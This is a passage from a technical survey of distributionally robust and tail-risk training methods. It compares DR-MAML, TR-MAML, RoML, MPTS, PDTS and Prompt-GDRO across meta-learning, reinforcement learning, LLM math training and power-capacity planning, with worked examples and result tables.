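| 5 | DR-MAML | 0.89 ± 0.04 | 2.91 ± 0.46 | 1.76 ± 0.02 |
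| 10 | TR-MAML | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.43 | 1.27 ± 0.28 |
| 10 | DR-MAML | 0.54 ± 0.01 | 1.70 ± 0.17 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |

The paper by Wang and colleagues gives TR-MAML's worst error as 2.28, probably a misprint for 2.82, which affects the comparison with DR-MAML. With 2.28, TR-MAML's worst error is 22 per cent below DR-MAML's, and tail averaging appears to give up protection on the worst task for a better average. With 2.82, the gap is 3 per cent, far inside the margins of error, so DR-MAML matches TR-MAML on the worst task and has a mean error 18 per cent lower. The ten-example results are similar, with nearly equal worst errors and a mean error 30 per cent lower for DR-MAML.

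DR-MAML's mean error was also lower than ordinary MAML's, at 0.89 against 1.02 with five examples and 0.54 against 0.66 with ten. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the change in the mix of tasks between training and testing. Averaging over the worst 30 per cent of tasks can raise the weight of the five large-amplitude training tasks from 5 per cent to at most about 17 per cent, while TR-MAML's adversary can raise it to 100 per cent. Some extra weight evidently helped on the test mix, and TR-MAML may have added too much. When Wang and colleagues varied the share, DR-MAML mostly kept the lowest mean error at shares of 20 per cent or more, but its results approached TR-MAML's at smaller shares.

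The image classification experiments used a share of 50 per cent. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-task accuracy, in per cent, with one example of each class. As before, the Omniglot averages weight the training alphabets by frequency and the new alphabets equally.

| Test | MAML | TR-MAML | DR-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5 characters, training alphabets | 98.4 / 82.4 | 97.4 / 95.0 | 97.1 / 84.0 |
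| Omniglot, 5 characters, new alphabets | 93.5 / 82.5 | 93.1 / 85.3 | 93.7 / 84.1 |
| Omniglot, 20 characters, training alphabets | 99.2 / 33.9 | 92.2 / 82.4 | 99.6 / 57.9 |
| Omniglot, 20 characters, new alphabets | 67.6 / 49.7 | 74.3 / 58.4 | 74.6 / 51.0 |
| *mini*-ImageNet, training tasks | 70.1 / 48.0 | 63.2 / 60.7 | 70.2 / 63.4 |
| *mini*-ImageNet, new tasks | 46.6 / 44.7 | 48.5 / 45.9 | 49.4 / 47.1 |

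On Omniglot, DR-MAML does worse than TR-MAML on the worst alphabet in every row. With 20 characters, its accuracy on the worst training alphabet is 24.5 points lower, although its average accuracy is 7.4 points higher. It doesn't reliably do better on its own objective either. On the new alphabets with 20 characters, accuracy over the worst half is 66.4 per cent for DR-MAML and 68.5 for TR-MAML. With five characters, DR-MAML has the lowest accuracy of the three learners on the training alphabets, both on average and over the worst half.

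The tail figures for the training alphabets are hard to interpret. For 20 characters, Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 99.2 per cent for MAML and a worst-half accuracy of 80.9. If both figures used the same weights, the worst half would be at least 98.4, because the better half cannot exceed 100. Equal weights don't explain the 80.9 either, since Collins and colleagues found an equally weighted mean of 76.5, and the worst half cannot exceed the mean. The averages and worst-alphabet accuracies are safer to compare.

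The cap on amplification may explain much of the Omniglot result. If there were only two alphabets, one with 26 characters and one with 40, giving them equal weight in the 20-character problems would multiply the smaller alphabet's weight by about 300,000. Averaging over the worst 50 per cent of tasks can at most double it. TR-MAML's equal sampling also favours small alphabets. DR-MAML's average weighted by frequency is high, which suggests that its training stayed close to the natural proportions.

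The result is reversed on *mini*-ImageNet, where DR-MAML beat TR-MAML both on average and on the worst training task, with accuracy on the latter of 63.4 per cent against 60.7. A learner that had solved the min-max problem would do at least as well on the worst training task as any other learner with the same network. This comparison is not a proof, because accuracy is not quite the loss that the adversary uses, but it indicates that TR-MAML's objective alone does not explain its lower average. Its training apparently stopped well short of the best min-max solution.

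Tail averaging also had an advantage in computation. In *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave every method the same number of updates, as in the earlier work, so the tail method needed twice as many tasks when it averaged over the worst 50 per cent. Part of DR-MAML's lead may come from having more tasks to choose from.

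### A better quantile and a leader-follower game

Lv and colleagues describe DR-MAML's two stages as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader selects the worst share of tasks for the current learner, and the follower takes a gradient step on those tasks. A solution is a choice of tasks and parameters that neither player can improve, given this order of play. Lv and colleagues settle for local solutions because finding a global one is computationally intractable.

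Near such a solution, each round provably shrinks the remaining distance by a constant factor. Convergence is slower if small changes in the parameters strongly affect which tasks are selected for the tail. The proof assumes that the selection changes smoothly with the parameters, which is least plausible for very small shares. In the hundred-task example with a 1 per cent share, the tail contains only the rare task when $w$ is below 0.5 and only a common task when $w$ is above 0.5, so the selection jumps at the solution, $w = 0.5$.

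Lv and colleagues also derive a bound on the tail loss for new tasks, but it is too loose to be informative at the shares used in their experiments. The bound includes a term equal to $(1-t)/t$ times the largest possible loss, which does not shrink as the batch grows. When the share $t$ is 50 per cent or less, this term is at least as large as the largest possible loss, so the bound holds for every learner, however badly it generalises.

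Their practical change is to estimate the quantile more accurately. DR-MAML takes the quantile directly from the sorted losses in the batch. Their version, DR-MAML+, places a small bell curve on each loss, adds the curves up, and takes the quantile from the resulting smooth distribution. On the sine curves, DR-MAML+ had smaller quantile errors than DR-MAML, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks in the batch.

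The gains in the learner itself were small:

| Test (tail share 50%) | Measure | MAML | DR-MAML | DR-MAML+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mini*-ImageNet, new tasks | Average accuracy | 46.6 | 49.4 | 49.9 |
| *mini*-ImageNet, new tasks | Worst-half accuracy | 44.6 | 47.5 | 48.1 |
| Robot navigation | Average return | −21.1 | −19.6 | −19.2 |
| Robot navigation | Worst-half return | −29.2 | −28.9 | −28.4 |

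Lv and colleagues attribute the similar results on *mini*-ImageNet to small batches. A better quantile helps little there because the loop uses it only to decide which tasks to keep. In a batch of four with a 50 per cent share, every threshold between the second and third highest losses keeps the same two tasks, so a more accurate threshold in that range has no effect.

### Oversampling hard tasks in reinforcement learning

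Reinforcement learners usually estimate the gradient by averaging $(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi$ over trajectories, which are whole attempts at a task. Here $R$ is the return, $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction that makes the trajectory more likely, and $b$ is a baseline that reduces noise, often a prediction of the return by a second network called a critic. Subtracting $b$ doesn't change the expected gradient, because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over all trajectories.

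This no longer works when the learner averages over its worst trajectories. Among bad trajectories alone, $\nabla \log \pi$ doesn't average to zero, and any baseline other than the return quantile biases the gradient, sometimes enough to reverse its direction. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem disappears when the learner averages over its worst tasks instead. The learner's policy affects how it acts in a task but not how often the task occurs. Each of the worst tasks keeps all its trajectories, good and bad, so $\nabla \log \pi$ again averages to zero and any baseline that doesn't depend on the policy's parameters adds no bias.

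The first algorithm, CVaR-ML, runs a batch of tasks and trains only on those with the lowest returns (the tail). The theorem holds exactly only if the algorithm correctly identifies the tasks in the tail, but in the experiments it ran each task just once before choosing. A task could therefore enter the tail because of one unlucky run, and training on that run brings back some of the bias that the theorem rules out.

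CVaR-ML also wastes data. It learns from a share $t$ of its runs, which raises the variance of the gradient by a factor of $1/t$ compared with using them all, or 20 at the 5 per cent share in most of the tests. Greenberg and colleagues therefore proposed RoML, which draws hard tasks more often instead of discarding easy ones:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from an adjustable distribution, such as an exponential distribution of rain intensity.
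2. Run the tasks and train on all of them.
3. Pick the tasks with the lowest returns, usually the worst fifth of the batch, and weight each by its natural frequency divided by its current sampling frequency.
4. Refit the distribution to those tasks, so that the next batch contains more of them.

The weights keep the sampler focused on the hard tasks in the natural task distribution. Without them, it would select the hard tasks from a distribution that it had already skewed toward hard tasks.

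In one test, an agent had to reach a target on the far side of an abyss, and rain made the bridge slippery. A learner trained to maximise average return took the short way across and occasionally fell. CVaR-ML and RoML, which were trained for the worst 1 per cent of tasks, took a longer route that avoided the risk. The detour takes longer in every kind of weather, but RoML's average return remained competitive, so its caution was not excessive in this case.

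The larger tests used simulated walking and running robots whose target speed, mass or body varied between tasks. RoML improved the mean return over the hardest 5 per cent of tasks in all 18 comparisons with its own base algorithm. For a running robot with varying mass, that return rose from 1,072 to 1,259. Some of the other gains were negligible. On one task with ten varying properties, the return rose from 1,140 to 1,141, with a standard deviation of about 30. The average return also rose in five of the 18 comparisons, so in most cases the extra attention to hard tasks brought no gain on ordinary ones.

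CVaR-ML failed to learn any of the running-robot tasks. With varying mass, its tail return was 38, against 1,072 for average training, even though it was meant to optimise the tail. The failure persisted after long training, and Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the effective batch was too small. A learner that trains only on its worst tasks may get little useful signal from them early on, when it cannot yet do the easy ones, and tail training then harms its performance on the hard tasks too.

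RoML needs more information and control than CVaR-ML. The user must control which tasks the learner trains on, know their natural distribution, and choose a family of distributions for the sampler. If the distributions in that family each have a single peak, the sampler can concentrate on only one kind of hard task at a time.

### Predicting hard tasks before running them

An exact method has to evaluate $B/t$ tasks to find the $B$ tail tasks it trains on. If the tail share $t$ is 10 per cent, it discards nine in ten of the tasks it evaluates. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of these evaluations with predictions. Its method, MPTS, trains a small network on the losses from earlier rounds to predict a new task's loss from a description of the task, such as the amplitude and phase of a sine curve. It then draws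 a large pool of candidates, ranks them by predicted loss plus a bonus for uncertainty, and runs only the top $B$.

This works only if the ranking changes slowly while the learner trains. Wang, Xiao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, one update leaves the order of all candidates unchanged if the learning rate is small compared with the smallest gap between any two of their losses. That gap can be tiny in a large pool, so the proof supports the general idea more than its use at practical learning rates. In the sine-curve test, the correlation between predicted and actual losses stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 but fell over time. In a simulated landing game, the correlation peaked above 0.6 and settled near 0.3.

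Rough predictions were enough to improve performance on the hardest tasks. In few-shot image classification with CLIP, a large pretrained image model, MPTS took 1.01 times the running time and memory of average training, while exact selection of the worst half took 1.33 times the running time and 1.61 times the memory. Compared with average training on six data sets, MPTS raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.3 points on the hardest 10 per cent of tasks and by 0.4 to 1.7 points across all tasks. On simulated robots that adapt to new tasks, its return over the hardest 10 per cent was more than 20 per cent higher than with average training, although its average return was sometimes slightly lower.

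MPTS usually beat exact selection too, which is surprising for a method meant to approximate it. But the two methods used different tail shares. Exact selection always kept half of its tasks, while MPTS could choose from a larger pool because its predictions take little compute. The results focus on the hardest 10 per cent. The bonus for uncertainty also makes MPTS try tasks that exact selection would ignore.

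Enlarging the pool can reduce performance. On sine curves, performance fell when the pool was eight times the batch. *Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built on an earlier version of MPTS and found that it collapsed at the same ratio on a walking robot with varying target speeds. The method kept selecting tasks from one narrow range. The paper proves that if difficulty has a single peak, the chance that all the selected tasks lie close to that peak approaches 100 per cent as the pool grows. Selecting one task in eight corresponds to a tail share of 12.5 per cent, so this is another case of over-conservatism, in which the learner trains on almost identical hard tasks and neglects the rest.

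Their method, PDTS, adds a reward for variety based on the distances between the selected tasks' descriptions. It also uses one random draw from the predictor's distribution instead of a mean plus a separate uncertainty bonus. These changes allowed a pool 64 times the size of the batch. The table shows each method's mean return over the hardest 5 per cent of tasks for a running robot. All the methods use PEARL as their base algorithm.

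| What varies | PEARL | RoML | MPTS | PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 847 ± 42 | 855 ± 35 | 945 ± 26 | 993 ± 26 |
| Mass | 1,118 ± 51 | 1,197 ± 59 | 1,209 ± 45 | 1,296 ± 41 |

PDTS leads MPTS by less than one and a half standard errors in each row, so its advantage here is uncertain. The evidence is stronger on tasks where a robot gets no chance to adapt. There, PDTS's return over the hardest 10 per cent of tasks exceeded average training's by more than 8 per cent on all three benchmarks, and by 73 per cent on the landing game. PDTS was also faster to reach average training's best average return, by a factor of 1.3 on that game and 2.4 on a pushing task.

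Qu and colleagues describe PDTS as nearly worst-case optimisation, because selecting one candidate in 64 corresponds to a tail share of 1.6 per cent. That figure exaggerates how conservative PDTS is, because the reward for variety forces the selection to include easier tasks. This has an effect similar to a larger share and may be why average returns held up. PDTS and MPTS both need informative task descriptions, and tasks with similar descriptions must be similarly difficult. Tasks can therefore be described by amplitude or engine strength, but not by an arbitrary index number.

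### Wrong labels and impossible tasks in the tail

The cap limits the influence of any one bad task, but it doesn't keep bad tasks out of the tail. Suppose that 5 per cent of tasks have wrong labels and always produce the highest losses. They make up a tenth of the tail when the learner averages over the worst 50 per cent of tasks, and half of it when the share is 10 per cent. When the share is 5 per cent or less, the learner trains only on mislabelled tasks.

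In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that DRO, including CVaR, performed relatively poorly and very unstably on large real data sets, and they identified outliers as a direct cause. Their method, DORO, discards the very worst cases before averaging over the next worst, and they report that it improves both performance and stability. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to another form of DRO and calls it an "optimistic" layer because it assumes that the worst cases are errors.

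That assumption can be wrong. In the hundred-task example, a filter that removes the worst 1 per cent removes the rare task and moves the solution to $w = 0$. If the task only looked different because of faulty labels, $w = 0$ is the best answer for all hundred tasks. If the task is real, its loss is now 1, slightly higher than under average training. The loss alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the filter protects against bad data by discarding the rare tasks that tail averaging was meant to help.

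The filter can also pick the wrong cases, because it relies on the current learner's losses, and a poor learner may have high losses on good data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO's algorithm has no guarantee of convergence and can fail even to estimate a mean from contaminated data.

Tasks with correct labels can cause similar problems if they are unsolvable. In the landing game, the strength of the main engine varied between tasks. Exact selection of the worst half had lower average returns than MPTS. It and a method that reweights groups of tasks had the lowest returns on the hardest 10 per cent. Wang, Xiao and colleagues attribute these low returns to frequent training on unsolvable tasks. MPTS also selected weak engines more often but kept sampling others, and it had the best returns on the hardest tasks.

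### Small batches and the choice of share

Rare tasks are also hard to measure. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that the events that determine CVaR are observed least often. A sample of 1,000 tasks gives only about 100 losses in the worst 10 per cent and ten in the worst 1 per cent. If the loss distribution is heavy-tailed, so that extreme losses are fairly common, a few of them can dominate the estimate. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) finds intrinsic limits to CVaR learning in such conditions.

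The batch size also limits the choice of share during training. A 10 per cent share of a batch of ten is one task, so DR-MAML's procedure becomes batch-worst training. In the hundred-task example this gives $w = 0.096$, close to the objective's solution of 0.1, but every update comes from one task. With a 2 per cent share, even a batch of 50 leaves one task, and training gives 0.39 instead of 0.5. Larger batches reduce the error, but on sine curves Wang and colleagues found that average performance first improved with batch size and then got worse. They describe the choice of batch size as an unsolved problem.

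Nobody has a general rule for choosing the share. Wang and colleagues set theirs by experiment. Their shares and those of Greenberg and colleagues range from 50 per cent down to 1 per cent, so the caps on amplification range from 2 to 100.

Because of the cap, a low CVaR guarantees a low average loss under any new mix in which no task becomes more than $1/t$ times as common, so someone who expects at most a tenfold increase can use a share of 10 per cent. This requires a forecast of how far the mix may change, and an overly cautious forecast can raise the average loss considerably. In the hundred-task example, allowing for a fiftyfold increase instead of a tenfold one raises it from 0.018 to 0.25. Trying several shares on held-out tasks avoids the forecast, but the person comparing them still has to decide how much average performance to give up for better performance on the worst tasks.

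## Limiting how far the adversary can shift the tasks

Averaging over the worst share of tasks limits the weight of each task separately. Other methods, using an idea from operations research, limit how far the whole mix of tasks can move from its usual proportions.

### A budget for things going wrong

Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, required a plan to remain feasible for every possible value of the uncertain data. In practice, this sets every uncertain coefficient to its worst value at once. Suppose a van has to carry 100 parcels with a nominal weight of 10 kilograms each, and each may be up to one kilogram lighter or heavier. Soyster's method requires a van that can carry 1,100 kilograms. But if each parcel is independently and equally likely to be one kilogram too light or too heavy, the chance that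 all of them are too heavy is less than one in $10^{30}$.

In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed protecting the plan against only a limited number of bad coefficients, written $\Gamma$. The van then needs room for $1000 + \Gamma$ kilograms and can certainly carry any load in which up to $\Gamma$ parcels are too heavy. A probabilistic guarantee covers the other loads. If $n$ coefficients vary independently and symmetrically around their nominal values, the probability of breaking the constraint is at most

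$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}.$$

For 100 parcels and a risk of at most 1 per cent, $\Gamma$ has to be about 30.4. A van that carries about 1,030 kilograms is therefore enough, and the reserve falls from 10 per cent of the nominal load to 3 per cent. The bound overestimates the risk, which is actually about 0.1 per cent for the light-or-heavy parcels. But the guarantee holds only if the parcels' weights vary independently. If the supplier overfills every parcel, the load exceeds the van's capacity by 70 kilograms.

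In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) describe a common limit in robust reinforcement learning that gives each combination of a state and an action its own "robustness budget", which bounds how far the adversary can change the probabilities of what happens next. All the combinations can then reach their worst permitted values at once, so this limit still works more like Soyster's. Nikulski and colleagues call worst-case analysis "overly pessimistic" and aim instead for good average performance over the permitted environments.

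### Three limits on the task weights

The simplest limit for a learner with many tasks is to mix the two objectives:

$$\min_w \; (1-\lambda)\sum_i \pi_i F_i(w) + \lambda \max_i F_i(w).$$

The adversary then controls only a share $\lambda$ of the weight. In the hundred-task example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the rare task gets a weight of $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ from the average and 0.1 from the maximum. The total is 0.109, so the learner settles at $w = 0.109$.

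Another limit uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the adversary's weights and the true frequencies is zero when they are equal, and is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The adversary may choose any weights whose divergence is within a given radius. Raising the rare task's weight $w$ from 0.01 to 0.1 requires $0.1\ln 10 + 0.9\ln(0.9/0.99)$, or about 0.145 nats, so a radius of that size gives $w = 0.1$. Raising the weight to 0.5 requires about 1.61 nats. At that radius or any larger one, the limit has no effect, and the learner reaches the min-max solution.

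The third option makes the adversary pay for concentrating its weights instead of setting a firm boundary. It maximises

$$\sum_i p_i F_i + \frac{1}{\eta}H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where the entropy $H$ is largest when the weights are equal. A larger $\eta$ makes concentration less costly. Because the weights must add up to one, the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ has to equal the same constant $\mu$ at the maximum:

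$$F_i - \frac{1}{\eta}(\ln p_i + 1) = \mu.$$

So $\ln p_i$ is $\eta F_i$ plus a constant, which gives the softmax weights

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\eta F_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta F_j}}.$$

Substituting these weights back into the penalised objective gives a log-sum-exp, $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_i e^{\eta F_i}$. This is a smooth version of the maximum that exceeds it by at most $(\ln n)/\eta$. If the tasks have unequal frequencies $\pi_i$, penalising the KL divergence from those frequencies instead gives weights proportional to $\pi_i e^{\eta F_i}$.

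In the hundred-task example, the two losses differ by $1 - 2w$, so the rare task's weight is $1/(1 + 99e^{-\eta(1-2w)})$. The learner's best response is to set $w$ equal to that weight. With $\eta = 3$, both are 0.1.

| Limit on the adversary | Solution $w$ | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed objective, 10% worst-case | 0.109 | 0.020 | 0.79 |
| Mixed objective, 25% worst-case | 0.26 | 0.071 | 0.55 |
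| Mixed objective, 49.5% worst-case or more | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KL radius 0.145 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.81 |
| KL radius 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.055 | 0.61 |
| KL radius 1.61 or more | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Penalty with $\eta = 3$ | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.81 |
| Penalty with $\eta = 10$ | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Penalty with $\eta = 100$ | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

An even mix of average and worst-case loss sounds like a compromise, but here it gives exactly the min-max solution.

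### Irreducible loss and very rare tasks

Researchers often replace a firm radius with a penalty, because for any set of losses some penalty has the same effect as the radius. But a different set of losses needs a different penalty. Suppose the rare task has an extra loss of 5 that nothing can remove. Its weight is already as high as the 10 per cent mixture or the radius of 0.145 allows, so $w$ stays at 0.109 under the mixture and 0.1 under the radius. Under the penalty with $\eta = 3$, the extra loss enters the exponent, and $w$ jumps from 0.1 to 0.999. A penalty that worked well therefore gives almost the same result as min-max training once one task is noisy enough. Measuring the loss in different units also changes the softmax weights, unless $\eta$ changes to match.

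An alternative is to weight tasks by rank. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, sort groups from worst to best and give the worst the most weight, with the extra weight shrinking logarithmically down the list. If only the eleven worst-ranked tasks in the hundred-task example are eligible for extra weight, the rare task gets 3.4 per cent of the total. A larger irreducible loss would not increase that weight, because the task is already ranked worst. Liu and colleagues report better results than group DRO on several data sets, including reviews by users who were not in the training data.

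The limits also differ in how much they amplify a task as it becomes rarer. The next table keeps each setting fixed and lowers the frequency of the conflicting task. It includes a KL limit in the reverse direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, with a radius that also gives tenfold amplification when that task's frequency is one in a hundred.

| Limit on the adversary | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
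|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed objective, 10% worst-case | 11 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$ at most 0.145 | 10 | 310 | 17,000 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$ at most 0.071 | 10 | 700 | 69,000 |
| KL penalty with $\eta = 3$ | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The mixed objective always gives the worst task at least a tenth of the weight, so it does little to reduce the influence of worst cases that almost never happen. For a one-in-a-million task, it raises the average loss from 0.000001 to about 0.01. The usual KL limit is stricter, but it still lets the adversary amplify a rare task's probability enormously, because moving a small amount of probability uses little of the KL radius. The penalty keeps this amplification below $e^3$, about 20, but only because these losses lie between 0 and 1. A 10 per cent tail share would limit amplification to ten in every column.

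### An adversary that generates tasks

When tasks vary continuously, as sine curves do, the adversary can generate a new distribution of tasks instead of weighting a list. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, do this with a normalising flow, a neural network that moves points around reversibly, so that the probability of each result can be computed exactly. Their method, AR-MAML, shares some of its creators with DR-MAML and repeats these steps:

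1. Draw task descriptions from the original distribution and pass them through the flow.
2. Adapt to the resulting tasks, as in MAML, and update the learner to lower their losses.
3. Update the flow so that tasks with above-average loss become more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original distribution.

The penalty comes from the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, which becomes infinite if the adversary drops any part of the original distribution. The adversary must therefore keep covering ordinary tasks, but it can make rare ones much more likely. On sine curves, the adversary moved probability towards large amplitudes.

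The table shows mean squared errors over five runs, each starting from a uniform distribution of tasks. The generated mix is the one AR-MAML's adversary had reached by the end of training.

| Test | MAML | TR-MAML | DR-MAML | AR-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curves, original mix, mean | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.479 | 0.459 |
| Sine curves, original mix, worst half | 0.858 | 0.868 | 0.793 | 0.782 |
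| Sine curves, generated mix, mean | 0.508 | 0.548 | 0.499 | 0.405 |
| Pendulum, original mix, mean | 0.648 | 0.694 | 0.634 | 0.627 |
| Pendulum, generated mix, mean | 0.672 | 0.724 | 0.669 | 0.660 |

On the original sine curves, TR-MAML's mean error was 8 per cent higher than MAML's, and it did no better on the worst half. AR-MAML did better than either on both measures. Its lead is largest on the generated mix, but that test favours it because it trained against the adversary that produced the mix. The generated mix was also hardly more difficult than the original for the other learners. When the original distribution was a bell curve instead of uniform, all the learners, including MAML, had lower errors on the generated sine curves than on the original ones. The original mix gives a fairer comparison, and AR-MAML's lead over DR-MAML is small there. With the bell curve, DR-MAML did slightly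 better than AR-MAML on the pendulum.

Wang and colleagues also trained on sine curves without the penalty. The adversary then generated tasks from only a narrow diagonal band of amplitudes and phases, and the learner failed badly on the original distribution. Unlike TR-MAML's adversary, which chooses among fixed tasks, this one can leave the learner with no training on most of the task space.

### Training for several radii

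A meta-learner can also prepare for several amounts of change and choose between them after training. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, train a set of policies, each against an adversary with a different radius. The smallest radius is zero, which gives average-case training. When the tasks arrive, their method, DiAMetR, chooses among the policies by Thompson sampling, which tries each policy with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far.

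Ajay and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a robot searches for an unknown goal and returns to it once found. If the robot reaches goal $g$ with probability $d(g)$ on each attempt, it needs $1/d(g)$ attempts on average. The policy that does best on average searches each goal with a probability proportional to the square root of its frequency. If ten of 100 goals account for 99 per cent of the training tasks, an adversary that can move 9 per cent of the tasks raises the combined share of the other 90 goals from 1 to 10 per cent, and an unrestricted adversary makes all the goals equally likely.

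| Policy trained for | Attempts, common goal | Attempts, rare goal | Average, training mix | Average, 10% rare goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 13 | 388 | 17 | 51 |
| A 9% shift | 20 | 180 | 22 | 36 |
| Any mix | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The middle policy needs about five more attempts on the training mix, but about 15 fewer if rare goals become ten times as common. The fully robust policy is far worse in both situations. The robot adapts more slowly because it has to explore more places, not because it moves more timidly.

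DiAMetR postpones choosing the radius but needs to try policies on tasks to choose it. Each trial of a policy takes several episodes, and the new mix of tasks has to stay fixed long enough for the results to be useful. The method therefore suits a robot that can tolerate a few failed searches better than one for which the first failure would be disastrous. Ajay and colleagues report that the method worked well on simulated robots under a wide range of changes.

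### Softer attacks on image classifiers

Researchers developed similar compromises for the adversarial training of image classifiers. TRADES (2019) minimizes the sum of the ordinary loss on unaltered images and a multiple of the largest change that the adversary can cause in the classifier's output. The multiplier plays the role of $\lambda$ in the mixed objective. Friendly adversarial training (2020) weakens the search by stopping soon after the classifier first gets the altered image wrong, rather than continuing to the most damaging change. Probabilistically robust learning (2022) requires the classifier to resist most, but not all, of the permitted changes.

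Ignoring a small share of changes makes sense for random disturbances such as sensor noise, but less so against a human attacker, who can search for the few changes that still work, even if they would rarely occur by chance. Larger networks and better loss functions can also recover clean accuracy without weakening the adversary, as the later CIFAR results showed.

### Reweighting prompts for language models

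In January 2026 a team at Tencent applied softmax weights to language models learning to solve mathematical problems. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, built on GRPO, a standard method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Their version, Prompt-GDRO, works as follows:

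1. Estimate how often the model solves each prompt at least once in eight attempts. This is the prompt's pass@8.
2. Sort the prompts into ten bins by pass@8, from bin 0 (below 10 per cent) to bin 9 (90 per cent or more), and update the bins as the model improves.
3. Keep a smoothed average $S$ of the training loss in each bin.
4. Multiply each prompt's contribution to the update by $e^{0.65S}$ for its bin, up to a maximum of 15.

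The team trained three sizes of Qwen3 model, with an average of four answers per prompt. A second method, Rollout-GDRO, gave some bins more answers than others and left the prompts' weights unchanged. The table shows pass@8 on test problems, in per cent.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
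| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Prompt-GDRO scored 9.7, 13.1 and 9.0 per cent higher than GRPO, a gain of 5 to 7 percentage points. Its average accuracy over eight attempts also rose on all six benchmarks at every model size, so there is no sign of over-conservatism. These figures have no margins of error, and they come from the best checkpoint of each run, which may overstate the performance of all three methods.

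The adversary put most of its weight on bins 6 to 8, which hold prompts that the model solves in 60 to 90 per cent of sets of eight attempts. By the paper's definition these are among the easiest prompts, although some of its captions mislabel the high-numbered bins as the hardest. A true min-max learner with failure rate as its loss would have concentrated on bin 0, which holds the hardest prompts.

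The choice of loss may explain this. The score $S$ comes from GRPO's training objective, not from the failure rate. GRPO subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, so the differences are all zero when every answer to a prompt fails or every answer succeeds. Impossible prompts and prompts that the model always solves therefore produce almost no loss by this measure. This keeps Prompt-GDRO from focusing on impossible prompts, but it also means that the gains don't show that worst-case training helps. Rollout-GDRO's similar gains suggest that much of the benefit may come from extra training on prompts that the model solves only sometimes.

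A smaller experiment on the MATH problem set measured accuracy on the worst group directly. A model trained with GRPO solved 33.9 per cent of that group's problems on the first attempt, compared with 37.7 per cent for a version of group DRO with fixed classes and 39.6 per cent for Prompt-GDRO. Prompt-GDRO's adversary spread its weight over about 24 groups, compared with about 12 for the version with fixed classes.

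### Extreme weather in power planning

A limit can itself cause over-conservatism if it measures the wrong kind of change. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, October 2026) studies planners who decide how much wind, solar and storage capacity to build. Many of them limit the adversary by the Wasserstein distance. This is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into another, where moving probability $m$ over a distance $d$ takes $md$ units of work.

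In a small example, electricity demand is 1, 1.5, 2 or 4 units, and the extreme value of 4 has a probability of 1 per cent. The adversary may do 0.15 units of work, measured as the probability moved times the distance. Unserved demand is expensive, so the adversary moves 7.5 per cent of the probability from 2 to 4, which raises the probability of the extreme event from 1 to 8.5 per cent. Without the extreme event, the adversary would less than double the probability of the highest ordinary demand under the same limit. The distance does not depend on how rare an event was, so a small move can multiply a tiny probability many times. The planner responds by adding 1.5 units of capacity, the most allowed, instead of 0.5.

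Shen and colleagues therefore measure the shift by a weighted sum of the Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence, with 97 per cent of the weight on the KL term. They report that this lowers the extreme event's worst-case probability in the small example to 4.79 per cent. But the mix they report is only about 0.04 from the original by the combined measure, although the stated radius is 0.15. An adversary that used the full radius could raise the event's probability to at least 10 per cent, more than under the Wasserstein limit alone. The improvement in this example therefore comes from a tighter limit, not from the KL term. Even at 4.79 per cent, the planner would still overbuild, because capacity beyond 0.5 units is worth building once the probability reaches 4.4 per cent.

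The test on a five-bus power network, a small standard model, gives better evidence because Shen and colleagues set both radii by the same procedure. They planned capacity with one part of a ten-year record and tested the plans on later data.

| | Wasserstein limit | With KL term |
|---|---|---|
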